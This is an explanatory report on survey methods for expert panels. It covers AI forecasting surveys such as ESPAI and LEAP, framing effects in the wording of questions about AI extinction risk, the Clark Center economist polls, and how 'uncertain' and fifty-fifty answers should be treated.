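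AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people left when they saw the questions about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, the median chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as in the whole sample.

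This last check is the most convincing, because people who have barely thought about a danger are unlikely to take a survey to warn about it. It cannot rule out, though, that sceptics stayed away for other reasons. When AI Impacts ran a fourth wave in 2024, it asked people who declined to take part why they had done so. Only 12 replied, and two cited objections to the likely consequences of such research.

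The organisers also compared respondents with people who did not reply. Women took part at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate, expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Having too few researchers from this second group would therefore make the survey's forecasts slightly too late and its risk estimates slightly too low.

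LEAP's organisers look for prominent experts whom policymakers might consult. They built lists from highly cited authors, leading conference papers, contributors to large AI models and staff at policy institutes. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports how many people on each list completed at least one of the first three surveys.

| List | People listed | Completed a survey | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
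| Computer science | 719 | 61 | 8.5% |
| Economics | 773 | 66 | 8.5% |
| Industry | 1,640 | 57 | 3.5% |
| Policy | 881 | 96 | 10.9% |

Together the lists seem to have supplied 280 of the panel's 339 experts. LEAP also invited 172 people whom other experts had recommended. The overall share of 7% is less than half of ESPAI's response rate, but LEAP takes far more time. ESPAI takes about a quarter of an hour, while the median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each monthly survey. LEAP pays its experts $2,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy. Even so, the number completing a survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, and then by 4%.

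LEAP's organisers could also compare respondents with the people they had invited, including those who did not join. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on the dangers of AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of respondents. The share working at a leading AI lab was 18% among those invited and 8% among respondents. When the organisers reweighted the answers to match the invited group more closely on these and other characteristics, the results barely changed.

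That is reassuring about the balance between the groups, but less so about the lab employees who did not take part. Reweighting gives more influence to those who did, on the assumption that they think like their absent colleagues. If the people closest to the most advanced models were too busy to take part, or were forbidden to discuss what they knew, reweighting could not recover their views.

### Insiders and outsiders

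A survey by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives some idea of how different those views might be. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's staff with US adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then.

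According to a Korean summary of the study, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the August 2026 survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 members of the public, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. But 59% of the staff said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of US adults who used AI at work.

In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the disagreement seems to come mainly from different expectations of what AI will be able to do, and much less from different views of how the labour market works.

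Critics of polling AI insiders argue that insiders have a stake in the answer. Employees with shares in an AI company gain if investors expect rapid progress, and the same expectation may make it easier for academics to get grants. People who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to work on it. But a financial interest can bias answers in more than one direction. An employee who wants to avoid regulation, for instance, has a reason to play down the risks while talking up the technology.

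Defenders of the insiders reply that outsiders do not know enough. Anthropic's staff may use models before the public does, and many of them write software, which AI does unusually well. Both would help explain why they report larger time savings. In ESPAI, 55% of the AI researchers surveyed said that concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

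Knowledge that helps a panellist answer one question may not help with another. Someone who trains models is well placed to predict what next year's model will do, but an economist or a hospital manager may better understand how fast hospitals or law firms will adopt it, because that depends on budgets, liability and habit. Anthropic's staff may also generalise too readily from their own jobs to everyone else's.

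The survey cannot separate better information from self-interest, since either would produce the same gap. LEAP's finding that people in industry forecast much like other experts counts somewhat against a general bias among practitioners, but only 20 of its 76 industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. A fairer test would put identical questions to lab staff, outside researchers who use the same models, and superforecasters, and score all three groups. It would need many questions on different subjects, because even if AI makes a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, more than 1,200 Anthropic employees will have been right about only one event.

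## Testing how much the wording moves the answer

Even a well-chosen panel may answer differently when its organisers reword a question. If both wordings ask about the same thing, or nearly the same thing, the difference is a framing effect. Nobody can detect a framing effect from a single wording, which is why the argument over anchoring in LEAP's scenarios stayed unresolved.

### How a split ballot works

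Suppose an organiser wants to know whether one word in a question matters. A split ballot takes five steps.

1. Write two versions of the question that differ only in that word.
2. Divide the panel into halves at random.
3. Show each half one version, so that nobody adjusts a second answer to match the first.
4. Compare the two halves' answers.
5. Work out how big a difference the random division could have produced by itself.

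For the last step, let *s* be the standard deviation of each half's answers (the usual measure of how widely they are spread) and *n* the number of people in it. The two averages will usually differ by less than this margin through chance alone:

Margin = 1.96 × √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Randomly dividing the panel makes the two halves alike, on average, except for the question they see. Comparing their answers is therefore fair even if the panelists are volunteers, though other people might react to the wording differently.

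Comparing separate surveys is much less informative. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at a Harvard talk a version of an ESPAI question about the chance of human extinction from AI. Before the talk, the 89 people in the main analysis gave an average of about 50%, compared with 16% among the researchers ESPAI surveyed. The audience version included an instruction to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", and it offered seven ranges instead of a blank for a number. Either change could have raised the answers. But the audience had also chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered more than two years after the researchers did, so it's impossible to tell how much of the gap came from the wording.

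### Framing or a difference in meaning

When a split ballot shows a difference, the organiser has to ask how someone with settled, consistent views would answer both versions. If that person would have to give the same answer to both, the difference is a framing effect. If one version describes a narrower event, that person could give it a lower probability but not a higher one.

Sometimes neither rule applies. Some ESPAI respondents estimated the chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within 30 years of HLMI, and their median answer was 80%. Others estimated the chance that machines would by then be vastly better than humans at all professions, and their median answer was 60%. Grace and colleagues present these as two framings of one question about an "intelligence explosion". But progress could speed up tenfold without machines being vastly better at every profession,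 so a consistent person could give both answers.

Some changes in wording have no visible effect. The 2023 ESPAI asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave some respondents a definition with an extra example about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' averages differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. With 1,329 respondents, a true difference of more than about 0.15 standard deviations would be hard to reconcile with that result.

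### Asking for years or for probabilities

ESPAI has two ways of asking when AI will reach a milestone. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the number of years until the milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years format, they give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (For HLMI the longest period is 40 years instead of 50, because of a mistake in an early survey that the organisers kept for consistency.) Each respondent gets one format, chosen at random, for the whole survey.

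The two formats should produce the same forecast. Someone who thinks HLMI has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should write "20 years" in one and "50%" in the other. But in 2023, the fixed-probabilities group put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years away, in 2057. The fixed-years format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues read the dates off curves fitted to each person's three answers, which may account for some of the gap, but a difference in meaning between the two questions can hardly explain it.

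Nobody has established the cause. People may treat a low number as the modest answer in both formats, even though a low number of years puts HLMI early and a low probability puts it late. The list of years may also act as a hint, since someone who sees 10, 20 and 40 may assume the organisers consider all three reasonable.

No one has shown which format is more accurate. Researchers could score both on milestones whose dates have passed, but they would need to include fields where progress was slow. If they used only a field that had moved faster than expected, the format that gives earlier dates would score better regardless of how accurate it is in general.

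### Tasks and occupations

The other large effect in ESPAI is the gap between answers about HLMI and FAOL. HLMI requires unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and FAOL requires the same for every occupation. Both questions include instructions to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

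In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents answered about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). These are the combined forecasts from each wave.

| Wave | Answers (HLMI / FAOL) | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 / 97 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years | 2025 | 2036 | 11 years |
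| 2022 | 461 / 202 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| 2023 | 1,714 / 774 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |

If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But in every wave, respondents predicted that FAOL would come more than sixty years after HLMI.

In the respondents' defence, a job may be more than its tasks. A nurse also decides what to do next, notices when something is wrong and takes responsibility for the result. Respondents who took "task" to mean something like folding laundry or translating a text could sensibly expect machines to do all such tasks long before they could run a hospital ward. Grace and colleagues accept that the relationship between tasks and occupations is debatable.

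This defence plausibly describes what respondents had in mind, but it does not fit the wording well. "Every task" should include deciding and noticing, and the definition of FAOL refers to an occupation as a "task". If the defence is right, many respondents answered a narrower question about HLMI than the one they were asked. The 2047 date would then be a poor guide to when they expected that machines could do every job.

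Grace and colleagues suggest several other causes. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption", so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars and other disasters. A rough calculation suggests that this explains little of the gap. The HLMI forecast rose from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, which implies about 30% by 2037, while the FAOL forecast for 2037 was only 10%. Disruption alone would account for the drop from 30% to 10% only if respondents gave it a two-in-three chance of preventing automation that would otherwise have arrived by then, and few can have been that pessimistic.

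The order of the questions may matter more. Before estimating when FAOL would happen, respondents estimated when the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher would be automated, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They had therefore just thought about a very hard case, which nothing in the HLMI question prompted respondents to do.

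Grace and colleagues also wonder whether people associate physical work more with occupations than with tasks. The occupations respondents named are some evidence against this. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common type, with 91 mentions, followed by the sciences with 77. Healthcare, where much of the work is physical, had 56. Respondents may also have considered adoption despite the instruction, but that would widen the gap only if they did so more often for FAOL.

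ESPAI cannot separate these causes because the two sets of questions differ in several ways at once. A better test would use four versions of the FAOL question, each with or without the instruction about disruption and with or without the earlier questions on particular occupations.

### Three questions about extinction

In 2023, each ESPAI respondent also received one of three questions, each about the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Two of the three had also appeared in 2022.

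| Cause named in the question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 |
| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 |

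Extinction caused by losing control of AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances, so it cannot be the more likely of the two. Yet respondents gave it a higher average probability in both waves. In 2023 the means differed by 3.2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2.3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The 2022 difference of 4.8 points was in the same direction but within its margin of error of 5.4. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy in 1983. People often find a specific story more believable than a general statement that includes it.

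The 100-year limit also makes the event narrower, and here the mean was lower, as it should be. But the 1.8-point difference was within the margin of 2.1. Respondents may have thought that nearly all the danger lay in the next century, or they may have paid little attention to the limit.

A change of format had a larger effect than any of these phrases. Almost everyone in the 2023 survey also divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The last category covers extinction and perhaps other disasters, yet its mean was only 9%. The question assumed that HLMI would exist, but that should, if anything, have raised the figure. Having to split the total among five outcomes may have discouraged high answers. The median was 5%, the same as for two of the three extinction questions, so someone comparing only medians would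 miss the difference.

Grace and colleagues also cite a far more extreme case. In 2023 Ezra Karger and colleagues asked college graduates in two ways about the risk that AI poses to humanity's existence. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave answers nearly a million times lower than the others. AI researchers are more used to numbers, so their answers would probably vary less, but ESPAI has not tested this.

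### Changing only the author's name

Economists have responded differently to the same statement depending on whose name was attached to it. For *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) recruited 2,425 economists in 19 countries in 2017 and 2018 and asked them all to rate the same 15 statements, mostly by prominent mainstream economists, on a five-point scale. For each statement, participants randomly saw either a mainstream author's name or that of someone further from the mainstream. One of the two names was false. A separate group saw no names.

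The researchers chose fairly obscure statements so that few people would spot the false names. They also listed each supposed author's affiliation and the title of one publication to make the difference in outlook obvious. For example, a statement about the obstacles facing women in economics appeared under the name of either Carmen Reinhart, a mainstream economist, or Diane Elson, who is further to the left.

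Average agreement was about 3.6 out of 5 when statements carried a mainstream name. A less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.26 points (0.22 standard deviations), as if about one economist in four had moved one step down the scale. Agreement fell on 12 of the 15 statements. With no name, agreement was 0.41 points (0.35 standard deviations) lower than with a mainstream name, and it fell on all 15 statements. Yet 82% of participants said that people should reject a claim only on the basis of its substance.

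The same researchers later repeated the experiment with 2,735 economics students in 10 countries. According to IZA's *Are economics students more influenced by source authority than argument substance?* (2025), the names again affected how much students agreed, and PhD students reacted more than twice as strongly to non-mainstream authors as other students did.

Javdani and Chang attribute their results to ideological bias and undue respect for authority. Marginal Revolution's *Ideological bias and argument from authority among economists* (2019), a blog post about an earlier version of the paper, objected that deferring to authority may be rational. Someone who is unsure about a claim can reasonably treat the author's reputation as evidence.

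Javdani and Chang reply that there is no objective measure by which the mainstream authors are more credible. They add that if the mainstream authors were more credible, the name should affect economists of all political views equally. Instead, a less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.05 standard deviations among economists on the far left and by 0.36 among those on the far right. Most of the less mainstream authors were to the left of the mainstream ones, so ideological bias would produce this pattern.

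The reply shows that politics helps predict which authors an economist trusts, but not that the trust is misplaced. Two economists who start with different beliefs about an author's record can both reason correctly and still react differently to the name.

The name attached to a statement can also change what it seems to mean. According to Marginal Revolution, the biggest drop was for a statement that economic discourse "is rhetoric; that is, an effort to persuade". Readers might take this as a remark about good writing if it came from a mainstream economist, but as an attack on the whole field if it came from a critic. The researchers deliberately used complex statements, which are easy to interpret in different ways.

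The result for the group without names is harder to interpret. Before starting, these participants read that the researchers had left out the sources so that people would judge the statements on content alone. The notice may itself have made them stricter.

A poll that asks AI researchers whether they agree with a famous colleague's warning will partly measure what they think of the colleague. The Clark Center's statements usually avoid this problem because they don't name an author.

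### Two polls on the minimum wage

Small differences between statements on the same subject can also mislead readers who remember only the subject. In 2013 the Clark Center asked its US panel whether raising the federal minimum wage to $9 an hour would make it "noticeably harder" for low-skilled workers to find work. In 2015 it asked whether raising the minimum gradually to $15 by 2020 would make the employment rate for low-wage workers "substantially lower" than under the status quo. The minimum was $7.25 both times. The blog Cafe Hayek (2017) gives the main percentages for the second poll.

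| | $9, "noticeably harder" (2013) | $15, "substantially lower" (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or strongly agree | 34% | 26% |
| Uncertain | 24% | 38% |
| Disagree or strongly disagree | 32% | 24% |
| No opinion or no answer | 11% | 12% |

The first proposal would have raised the minimum wage by 24%, and the second would have more than doubled it. Fewer economists predicted job losses from the larger increase, though one would expect more to do so. The shares agreeing and disagreeing each fell by 8 points, and the share answering "uncertain" rose by 14.

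The panellists' comments suggest two reasons. Some thought "substantially" was too strong. Richard Schmalensee of MIT wrote in 2015 that employment would probably be lower, but that "substantially lower" was "not clear at all". Others thought $15 was too far outside past experience. Eric Maskin of Harvard was not sure they could learn much from earlier studies, because the increase was so big.

These are differences in meaning, so an economist could consistently agree with one statement and disagree with the other. The two polls can't show how much each difference mattered, because the amount, the timing, the outcome, the word for its size and some of the panel's members all changed together. Quoting the 26% as the share of economists who thought a $15 minimum would reduce employment leaves out people like Schmalensee. The Clark Center avoided this problem in another statement by asking only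 whether a $15 minimum would "lower employment for low-wage workers in many states".

The panel is too small for a useful split ballot. In 2015 it had 42 members, so each group would have had 21. If about half the members agreed with a statement, the two groups could differ by 30 percentage points through chance alone. The center could instead give every member both versions some weeks apart, with half the panel seeing them in the opposite order. It could then compare each economist's two answers, although some might remember their first answer and try to be consistent.

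### Reporting a range

ESPAI's 2023 extinction questions illustrate how to report a split ballot. The mean answer was 16.2% when the question referred to AI advances and 19.4% when it referred to losing control. Sampling error, the uncertainty from asking a limited number of people, is about ±1.2 points for the first figure and ±2.0 for the second. A fair summary would be "16% to 19%, depending on the wording, with a margin of 1 to 2 points on each". These margins do not account for the possibility that researchers who did not respond hold different views.

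If a report instead pooled all 1,982 answers, the mean would be 17.3%, with a margin of 1.1 points, or roughly 16.2% to 18.3%. That looks more precise than either separate result, but the interval excludes the 19.4% from the second wording. The pooled mean also depends on how many people saw each version. If the organisers had swapped the sizes of the two groups, it would have been 18.3% without any change in people's answers. Surveying four times as many people would halve the sampling error but leave the gap between the wordings at about 3 points.

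For many purposes, 17% would still be a harmless summary, but it misleads when an important threshold lies inside the range. Of those who saw the question about losing control, 51.4% gave a probability of at least 10%, while fewer than half did so for each of the other two questions. The claim "Most AI researchers see at least a 10% chance" is therefore true for only one of the three wordings. An average of the three shares would be below half and would hide this difference.

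Averaging is worse still when the questions may describe different events. The midpoint between the 2023 forecasts for HLMI and FAOL is about 2082, which matches neither group's forecast. Weighting the forecasts by the number of answers moves the average to 2068, only because the organisers put the HLMI question to more people. If tasks and occupations differ, neither average answers any question in ESPAI. If they don't, the 69-year gap between the forecasts is much better evidence of how firmly researchers hold their views than any single date.

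Averaging makes most sense when two versions ask for the same thing and nobody knows which works better. Grace and colleagues average their two time formats with equal weight. If one format's dates are too early and the other's are too late, the average will probably be closer to the truth. If both are too late, the average will be worse than the earlier one.

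## Handling "uncertain" and fifty-fifty answers

A midpoint answer is "uncertain" or "neither" on a Likert item, or 50% on a probability question. In the Clark Center's first US poll on AI and growth, 19 of the 38 economists who voted gave a midpoint answer. Some may have weighed the evidence carefully and found it balanced, while others may hardly have thought about it, and nobody can tell which from the votes alone.

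### Five reasons to answer "uncertain"

The Clark Center asked its European panel whether advances in AI were "likely to create deep challenges for society" that would be "difficult to anticipate, plan for, and contain". A panellist could answer "uncertain" for different reasons.

| Reason | What the panellist thinks | What the organiser can do |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced evidence | I know the research, and it points both ways. | Report it as a view about the evidence |
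| No knowledge | I haven't studied this. | Leave it out of the count of informed views |
| Ill-posed statement | The challenges will be deep but easy to anticipate. | Split the statement and ask again |
| Small effect | There will be challenges, but "deep" is too strong. | Ask about direction and size separately |
| Reluctance | I have a view but don't want newspapers to quote it. | Ask in confidence |

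A follow-up question can separate most of the reasons for answering "uncertain". It could ask "Which of the following best explains why you chose 'uncertain'?" and let panellists answer that the evidence is mixed, that they don't know the evidence well enough, that the statement is unclear or combines several claims, or that the effect is smaller than the statement implies. Identifying reluctance to be quoted requires a confidential question, because panellists who feel it are unlikely to admit it under their own names.

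Before a vote, the Clark Center usually sends panellists a draft so they can point out unclear wording, according to Gordon and Dahl. Its "no opinion" option should also filter out some panellists who lack knowledge. Small effects still cause problems, as Richard Schmalensee's comment on the $15 minimum wage showed.

### How often economists choose it

In the panel's first 80 questions, 24.5% of the answers were "uncertain" or "no opinion". In the archive up to August 2016, 1,469 of the 7,024 votes on the five-point scale (21%) were "uncertain", according to a later analysis on the blog pstblog. The second figure leaves out "no opinion", so comparing the two rates doesn't show whether panellists became more decisive. Among those who voted on AI and growth, 50% chose "uncertain", more than twice the archive's average.

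A large academic literature makes "uncertain" answers much less common, but a small one reduces them only slightly. Gordon and Dahl estimated that questions with at least a few publications drew about 5 percentage points fewer midpoint answers than questions with none. Economists voting in 2023 on the effects of AI up to 2053 had little direct evidence, so a high rate of "uncertain" answers was to be expected.

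The rate also depends on who is answering. Men were about 8 points less likely than women to give a midpoint answer. The gap was still 7 points when Gordon and Dahl compared answers to the same question and adjusted for how confident each person usually was. In that comparison, specialists in a subject were 3 points less likely than other panellists to be uncertain about it. Gordon and Dahl also wrote that younger economists were less willing to express an opinion, but the age differences they estimated were only 1 or 2 points and could easily be due to chance.

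Later work found the same difference between men and women. On the panel that Sievertsen and Smith studied, women made up 21% of the members but gave 19% of the opinions and only 14% of the strong ones. Per member, women therefore gave strong opinions at about 60% of the men's rate. The website Economics Observatory reports that men on the US and European panels were more willing than women to give opinions.

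Sarsons and Xu (2021), in *Confidence Men?*, traced the confidence gap between male and female economists mainly to questions outside their own fields. Women may be more aware of the limits of their knowledge, or they may understate what they know. Gordon and Dahl suspected that men might be more prone to "expert bias", or claiming more certainty than the evidence justifies. Researchers would have to score the answers against outcomes to determine which explanation is right.

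The gender gap in midpoint answers should have only a small effect on the panel's verdict. If the Clark Center replaced ten men on a 41-member panel with ten women, an 8-point gap would raise the expected share of midpoint answers by only 2 points.

### What the confidence ratings add

These are the average confidence ratings, out of 10, for each kind of vote in pstblog's analysis.

| Vote | Number of votes | Average confidence |
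|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree | 1,347 | 8.2 |
| Agree | 2,902 | 5.6 |
| Uncertain | 1,469 | 4.3 |
| Disagree | 992 | 5.5 |
| Strongly disagree | 314 | 7.8 |

People who voted "uncertain" were less confident on average than people who voted "agree". This suggests that many of them knew less, since people who saw the evidence as balanced might be about as confident as those who agreed. But confidence ratings varied more for "uncertain" than for any other answer, which fits a mixture of people like Caroline Hoxby, who was completely confident that she was uncertain, and people who had almost no opinion.

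In the first poll on AI and growth, the average confidence was 4.6 for "uncertain" and 4.4 for "agree". The economists who answered "uncertain" were about as confident as usual, but those who agreed were more than a point below the archive's average for that answer. The two groups' views were probably closer than their votes suggest.

Confidence ratings also depend on who gives them. Gordon and Dahl found that panellists were about 0.7 points more confident in their own field and 1.1 points more confident when the literature was large, as one would hope. But economists with doctorates from Chicago were also 1.5 points more confident than those with doctorates from Berkeley. Women's ratings averaged 0.22 points lower than men's, according to a passage from Sarsons and Xu quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The gender confidence gap in economics* (2021).

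Confidence also varies with ideology. In *Are economists overconfident?* (2023), which used the same panel, economists whose answers followed a consistent ideological pattern reported more certainty than their colleagues, but only on topics closely related to the divide between free markets and government intervention. If they simply knew more economics or were more self-assured by nature, we would expect them to be more certain on other topics too. An organiser who weights votes by confidence therefore gives some extra influence to temperament and ideology.

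### Too many 50% answers

The same problem appears when people answer with probabilities. Surveys that asked people the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, got suspiciously many answers of exactly 50%. In two studies, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found that this excess disappeared when people answered on a scale with the options marked. They concluded that some people given a blank to fill in wrote "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", an everyday way of saying they had no idea.

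Fifty-fifty answers that mean "I don't know" can distort an average. Suppose 80 people give estimates of a small risk that average 20%, and another 20 people write 50% because they have no idea. The overall average rises to 26%. A survey researcher can estimate the excess by comparing the number of 50s with the shape of the rest of the distribution. *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) uses this approach to redistribute the excess. In the example, spreading the 20 excess answers evenly from 0 to 100% would leave the average at 26%, because those answers would still average 50%. Excluding them as "don't know" would return it to 20%.

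Asking people what they meant by 50% gives more direct evidence. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then asked whether the answer was a good estimate or they did not know. People who had said 50% were more likely than others to explain that they had no idea or that no one could know. People who chose those explanations also gave probabilities that were less closely related to their actual health.

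Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, then tested a remedy on 5,366 people in the Netherlands. They randomly assigned people to type a number, click on a line from 0 to 100%, or click on the line and then refine their choice under a magnifier. Everyone answered questions about risks such as flu, heart disease and death. Answers of exactly 0, 50 or 100% made up 31% of typed answers, compared with 5% of answers on either visual scale. The share of answers at exactly 50% was 10 percentage points lower on the plain line than among typed answers.

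Part of this drop is an artefact, since the line recorded two decimal places and a click aimed at 50% could land on 50.37%. After rounding to whole numbers, the drop in 50s was only 4 points, and some of those people may have aimed at 50% and landed on 49% or 51%. More importantly, the answers became no less informative. They were related to people's age, health and use of flu jabs about as closely as the typed answers were, and sometimes slightly more closely.

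### Rounding

A 50% answer can also be a rounded 46% or 57%. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari proposed in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010) that researchers use all of a person's answers to infer how coarsely they round, then treat each answer as a range. If someone uses only 0, 50 and 100, their "50" could mean anything from 25% to 75%. A "50" from someone who rounds to the nearest 10 means 45% to 55%.

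*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) applied the idea to seven waves of the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of Americans aged 50 and over, and found that the share of 50% answers varied greatly with the subject. It was 34% for whether the stock market would rise over the next year, 13% for losing a job within a year, and 5% for leaving any inheritance, which people know more about than the stock market.

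About half of the respondents rounded more finely near the ends of the scale than in the middle, while only about 5% did the reverse. So an answer of 3% or 97% is usually more precise than an answer of 50%. Rounding habits were also fairly stable, with about 80% of people staying in the same rounding category or moving to a neighbouring one between waves two years apart. The organisers of an expert panel could therefore learn how coarsely each member rounds by asking for many probabilities.

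Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, examined whether people round because they are vague about the probability itself. They asked 1,255 people in the same study how likely they were to develop dementia. Anyone who gave a number then had to say whether it was exact or rounded. People who had rounded could give a more exact number or, if they were uncertain, a range such as "between 30 and 40 percent".

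| First answer | Exact | Rounded, then gave a precise number | Gave a range or felt unsure of the chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 35% | 14% | 47% |
| 0% | 73% | 8% | 16% |
| 50% | 28% | 24% | 48% |

The typical range was 20 percentage points wide, but one in ten was 80 points or wider. People who first said 50% were hardly more likely than respondents overall to be imprecise, and their ranges were no wider than those of people who gave other numbers. This counts against the idea that an answer of 50% mainly means "no idea".

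The results also count against a rival theory, the "modal response hypothesis". Hudomiet and Willis, in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data*, treat answers of 0, 50 and 100% as signs of great uncertainty. Their model did well at predicting the unusually high number of these answers. But nearly three-quarters of the people who put the chance of dementia at 0% said their answer was exact.

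The two lines of research conflict less than they seem to, because they used different follow-up questions. Someone who has no idea and says "fifty-fifty" might still call the answer exact if the only other option is to say they rounded. The dementia survey would then count them as having a precise belief, while the Dutch survey would let them choose "I actually have no idea." Both studied the general public. In the Dutch experiment, people who were less comfortable with numbers were about 9 percentage points more likely to type 0, 50 or 100%, so the excess of these answers is probably smaller among economists and AI researchers.

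### The safety and cost of answering 50%

Always answering 50% is safe because it guarantees a Brier score of 0.25. Over ten questions, a person who always says 90% averages 0.41 if five of the events happen, 0.25 if seven do and 0.17 if eight do. They have to be right more than 70% of the time to beat someone who always says 50%. In general, the break-even point is halfway between 50% and the stated probability, so someone who always says 80% has to be right more than 65% of the time.

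A constant 50% can't show any knowledge, because it earns the same score whether every event happens or none does. It is also a poor answer for rare events. If 5 out of 100 events happen, answering 50% every time scores 0.25, while answering 5% every time earns a better score of about 0.05. Converting "uncertain" votes into 50% before scoring can therefore make a panel look much worse than it was, especially if its members thought an event unlikely but weren't sure enough to vote "disagree".

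### Three percentages from one vote

The treatment of midpoint answers can also decide the headline. Suppose a panel has 40 members, of whom 14 agree with a statement, 4 disagree, 18 are uncertain and 4 have no opinion. There are three reasonable ways to report the level of agreement:

- 14 of all 40 panellists, or 35%
- 14 of the 36 who voted on the five-point scale, or 39%
- 14 of the 18 who took a side, or 78%

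"Only 35% of economists agree" could make readers think that most disagree, when only 10% do. "78% of economists agree" hides that more than half of the panel took no side. The simplest solution is to publish all four counts.

A follow-up question asking uncertain panellists why they chose that answer could change the results further. Suppose 9 of the 18 say the evidence is balanced, 4 don't know it well enough and 3 find the statement unclear. The other 2 think the effect is too small to count as "substantial", the word used in the statement, so they disagree with it. The panel now has 14 who agree, 6 who disagree, 9 who find the evidence balanced, 8 without an informed view and 3 who find the statement unclear. Agreement among those who took a side falls from 78% to 70%, and the organiser also learns that the statement needs rewriting.

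### Remedies for statements about AI risk

Given the statement "AI poses a substantial risk of causing human extinction this century", a researcher who puts the chance at 5% might agree because that is alarmingly high for extinction, or disagree because extinction is unlikely. They might also choose "uncertain" because they can't tell what the organiser meant by "substantial".

Removing the midpoint would force this researcher to choose, but the choice would mostly depend on how they read "substantial". A forced choice works better for people who have a definite lean and are avoiding commitment, but it adds noise when people have no lean. If the 18 uncertain panellists in the example each tossed a coin, total agreement among the 36 voters would usually fall between 53% and 75%. Gordon and Dahl's results also favour keeping the midpoint, since panellists used it much less when there was a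 large literature. The Dutch results don't support removing it either, because people using the visual scales could still choose 50%.

An AI panel could record why experts choose the midpoint by replacing "uncertain" with "the evidence is balanced", "I don't know enough" and "the statement is unclear". The 2012 survey gives some support for this, because people's explanations helped to identify less informative probabilities. But experts who are embarrassed to admit ignorance may choose "the evidence is balanced" instead. The Clark Center's existing split between "uncertain" and "no opinion" may not work as intended either. Gordon and Dahl combined the two answers because both had very similar relationships with the other characteristics they measured, although people with different reasons can still produce similar patterns.

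Asking for a probability next to the Likert item is the most useful remedy for this statement. It would distinguish a researcher who says 5% from one who says 50%, even if both vote "uncertain". Panellists could then add a range, such as 1% to 20%, to show how sure they are of the number. For very small risks, Bruine de Bruin and Carman describe a two-step scale that shows a magnified 0 to 1% range only to people whose first answer falls within it. In earlier research, this scale reduced the number of 0% answers and made the probabilities better predictors of attitudes and behaviour. Critics had found that showing everyone a magnified low end from the start pushed answers downwards.

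Asking respondents to write a probability in a blank would bring back the excess of 50s. ESPAI used blanks for its extinction questions, and in the 2023 survey the mean answer to the question about AI advances was 16.2%. If one respondent in ten had written 50% to mean "no idea", the mean among the others would have been 12.4%. Excluding those answers would probably have changed the median, which was 5%, much less. If respondents can also give a range, the organiser should decide in advance which answer to score, because in the dementia survey a sizeable share of the people who gave a range chose one that did not include their first answer.

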